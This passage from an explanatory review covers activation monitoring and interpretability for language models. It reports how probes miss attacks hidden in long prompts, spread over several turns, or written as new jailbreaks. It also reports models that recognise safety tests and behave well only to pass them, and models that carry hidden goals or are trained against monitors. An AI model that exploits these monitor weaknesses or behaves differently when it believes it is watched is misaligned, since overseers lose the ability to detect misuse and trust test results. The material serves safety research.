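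A correlation in a probe's training data may not hold when the probe is used. The Gemini researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts and conversations, then measured how many attacks each method missed in other kinds of prompt.

| Attacks | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
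| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. A request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 1,000 gives an average of 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of almost exactly −1. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Testing on long prompts revealed the problem with averaging over all the tokens. Patching would have missed it, because a short request barely changes the average in a long prompt whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

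In the other rows, the selected probe still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a monitor on agents, which work through long sessions of requests, reasoning and tool calls. The monitor reads one layer of Reflection AI's model Beam and gives each token a score that also depends on earlier tokens. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

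| Test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Passages within agent sessions | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Whole sessions, synthetic | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Whole sessions, from deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Single requests from an outside benchmark | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | none in the test | 0.6% |

On the passages, the monitor did much better than Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text and caught 72.7%. On single requests, Kimi K3 caught almost as many as the monitor (75.5%) with about half as many false alarms. Real traffic was harder than synthetic traffic, especially at a stricter threshold. When Alfano and colleagues allowed only 1% of harmless validation sessions to trigger an alert, the monitor caught 92.1% of harmful sessions in synthetic traffic but 72.7% in real traffic.

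These figures measure agreement with a language model's labels, which were sometimes wrong. When the researchers read passages labelled harmless that the monitor had flagged in harmful sessions, many seemed to contain harmful content. The monitor also reduced the share of recorded jailbreak attacks that succeeded without an alert from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker got no feedback from the monitor, so this result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

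When misuse is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose one session in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor caught 94.1% of harmful sessions overall, so in a million sessions it would catch about 941 of the 1,000 harmful ones. In the main test it flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, many of which were deliberately difficult. At that rate it would also raise about 54,300 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. At its lower false-alarm rate for ordinary coding, about 14% of alerts would be correct.

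One solution is to use the probe for the clear cases and send the rest to a language model. For Gemini, sending 8% of prompts to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. This cascade still misses attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because those prompts never reach the language model.

Running a probe on every token also slows serving. With 64 simultaneous users, the monitor on Beam reduced output by 0.6% when it ran on its own GPU. When it shared a GPU with the model, it reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

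In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked for detectors that need no training. They picked individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They could still be useful for a harm that nobody has labelled yet.

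An operator also has to keep testing a monitor after deployment. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research hadn't systematically tested whether a probe stays reliable after routine updates to the model it monitors. A monitor may also become less accurate if a model is trained against it, because that training can reward the model for whatever the monitor fails to detect.

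### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers thought to label, so researchers at Anthropic have built tools that describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

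The *J++ lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present in *Circuits Updates*, applies one fixed linear map per layer to read out the concepts that the model represents there. They build each map by averaging gradients over many tokens, after discarding groups of activations that give poor readings.

Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

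One reason for caution about natural language autoencoders is that their training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. Several descriptions could allow equally good reconstructions, just as several sets of sparse autoencoder features can, and the two copies could come to rely on wording that means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful explanations. Their tests show that the descriptions become more informative as training continues, and they checked their main findings with other methods. This is enough evidence to use the descriptions for generating hypotheses, but to block requests automatically, an operator would also need to know how often the descriptions are wrong.

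Even a correct description wouldn't show that the model uses the information. This limitation applies to one of the tool's main findings, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's activations indicated that it had recognised a test, although it hadn't said so.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make safety tests misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

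Recorded activations can show that a model recognises a test, but not that its good behaviour depends on recognising it. Two models could recognise every test and behave well in all of them, even though only one would behave as well if it took the situation to be real. Their test recordings could be identical, as they were for networks A and B. If a model fails to recognise some tests, an auditor could compare its behaviour in those with its behaviour in the rest. But the unrecognised tests may differ in other ways, such as offering less incentive to misbehave.

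Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic intervened on the model instead. They derived a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. More elaborate methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

The increase shows that this edit changes the model's behaviour. Concluding that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test also requires ruling out side effects, which Nanda and colleagues consider a core difficulty in such experiments. Subtracting a direction can disturb anything else that lies along it, including concepts unrelated to tests. A useful control would be to subtract other directions of the same length. If that also raised misaligned behaviour to 8%, general disruption would explain the increase.

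Even with good controls, 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtraction only partly removed evaluation awareness, so the true rate in these scenarios could be higher. It could also be lower, if the edit weakened something else that normally prevents misbehaviour. The test scenarios are also not a random sample of what users ask.

The experiment measured an average over many tests. An auditor who wants to explain one answer can rerun that scenario with the same random seed and the direction subtracted, to see whether the subtraction changes that answer from good to bad. If it doesn't, the model may still have recognised the test, because it could have more than one reason to behave well. A high attribution for the same direction would establish only its direct effect on the next token, and an answer usually contains hundreds of tokens that depend on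 one another.

### Predicting what an edit will do

The steering experiment also shows how recordings can suggest an edit. The two prompts were enough to find the direction, but it took an intervention to learn what subtracting it would do. Evidence gathered without intervening can make such guesses fairly good. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons chosen for what activated them and what they wrote steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour. This makes sense, because an edit can change an answer only through the components that read it.

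An edit that works on one set of prompts may fail on others. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and steering vectors that had the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs. An intervention is the right kind of evidence for this task, but it has to cover the prompts where the edit will apply. Running it on more prompts of the same kind would only make the average for those prompts more precise.

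The strength of evidence needed also depends on what the edit is meant to achieve. Unlearning methods, for example, are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If a model scores lower on a cybersecurity test after such an edit, the edit lowered the score. But Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who needs the knowledge gone must have an assurance that no other prompt or edit can bring it back.

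### Searching and giving assurance

Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 components matter for some behaviour. An analyst scores all of them by attribution, which flags 90% of the components that matter and 5% of those that don't. These rates are invented, and agreement between gradients and patches varies widely between models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 90 | 10 | 100 |
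| Don't matter | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The analyst now has to patch 585 components instead of 10,000. Only 15% of the flagged components matter, but patching will identify the false alarms. This is an excellent result for a search, because someone who wants a component worth studying, or one whose suppression fixes a fault, has 90 to choose from and may need only one.

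The same result is of little use to someone who wants to claim that no other component matters. Ten do, and the analyst doesn't know which. Patching a random sample of the unflagged components would help only a little:

- With 500 extra patches, which almost doubles the work, there is still a 58% chance of finding none of the ten.
- A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 2,400 patches.
- A 95% chance of finding all ten takes about 9,370, nearly all of the 9,415.

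A fast screen saves almost no work when the goal is to find every component that matters. The analyst can lower the threshold to miss fewer of them, but then has to patch more components.

Gradients systematically miss some kinds of component, and even patching every component one at a time can miss a backup. Testing every pair of components would take about 50 million runs per prompt pair and would still miss effects that appear only when three components are changed at once.

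An assurance needs an argument that covers the untested cases. A proof from the weights or the architecture can provide one. AtP*'s statistical bound on missed effects can too, if effects are roughly additive.

Nanda, whom Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, expects interpretability to be able to "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". This is right about current methods because nobody knows how often they miss a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit found nothing, the chance of a hidden goal would fall to about 1%. The drop is large, but it depends on the 90% detection rate. Researchers can estimate that rate for goals they have put into a model themselves, but the estimate may not hold for goals that arise by accident. The UK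 AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### The argument over pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such guarantees to be useful. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a practical goal and a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and judge them by results. On this view, the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded because it showed that a safety test had stopped working and partly repaired the test, even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model.

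They recognise that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test made up of such cases but fail to detect strategic deception. They propose to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if researchers can rule out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They argue that researchers need an identification result to predict when a method will stop working. Such a result shows them which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if it is false.

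Both sides use the same example. The DeepMind researchers had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, because the features are easier to interpret, but this turned out to be mostly false. The pragmatists think this shows the value of proxy tasks, since they learned more from it than from months of improving reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the failure was predictable, because the training data had never determined which features should carry over to new data.

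The pragmatic position is stronger when feedback arrives quickly. The company that runs a misuse monitor can label a sample of last week's traffic, measure the error rate and retrain the probe without needing a theory of what the probe detects. The linear probe's failure on long prompts was also predictable without causal analysis, from how the probe calculates its average. An operator who tests on enough kinds of prompt will find many such failures before they do much harm.

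Feedback is much weaker for a behaviour that a model might show only once, or only when it believes nobody is watching. Good results on proxy tasks are then weak evidence about the case that matters, so it is hard to avoid requiring stated assumptions, but a guarantee is only as reliable as those assumptions. The method based on paired texts would need realistic scenarios that differ in little except whether they look like a test, in order to separate evaluation awareness from everything that usually accompanies it. Nanda and colleagues chose steering as their example partly because such data is very difficult to construct.
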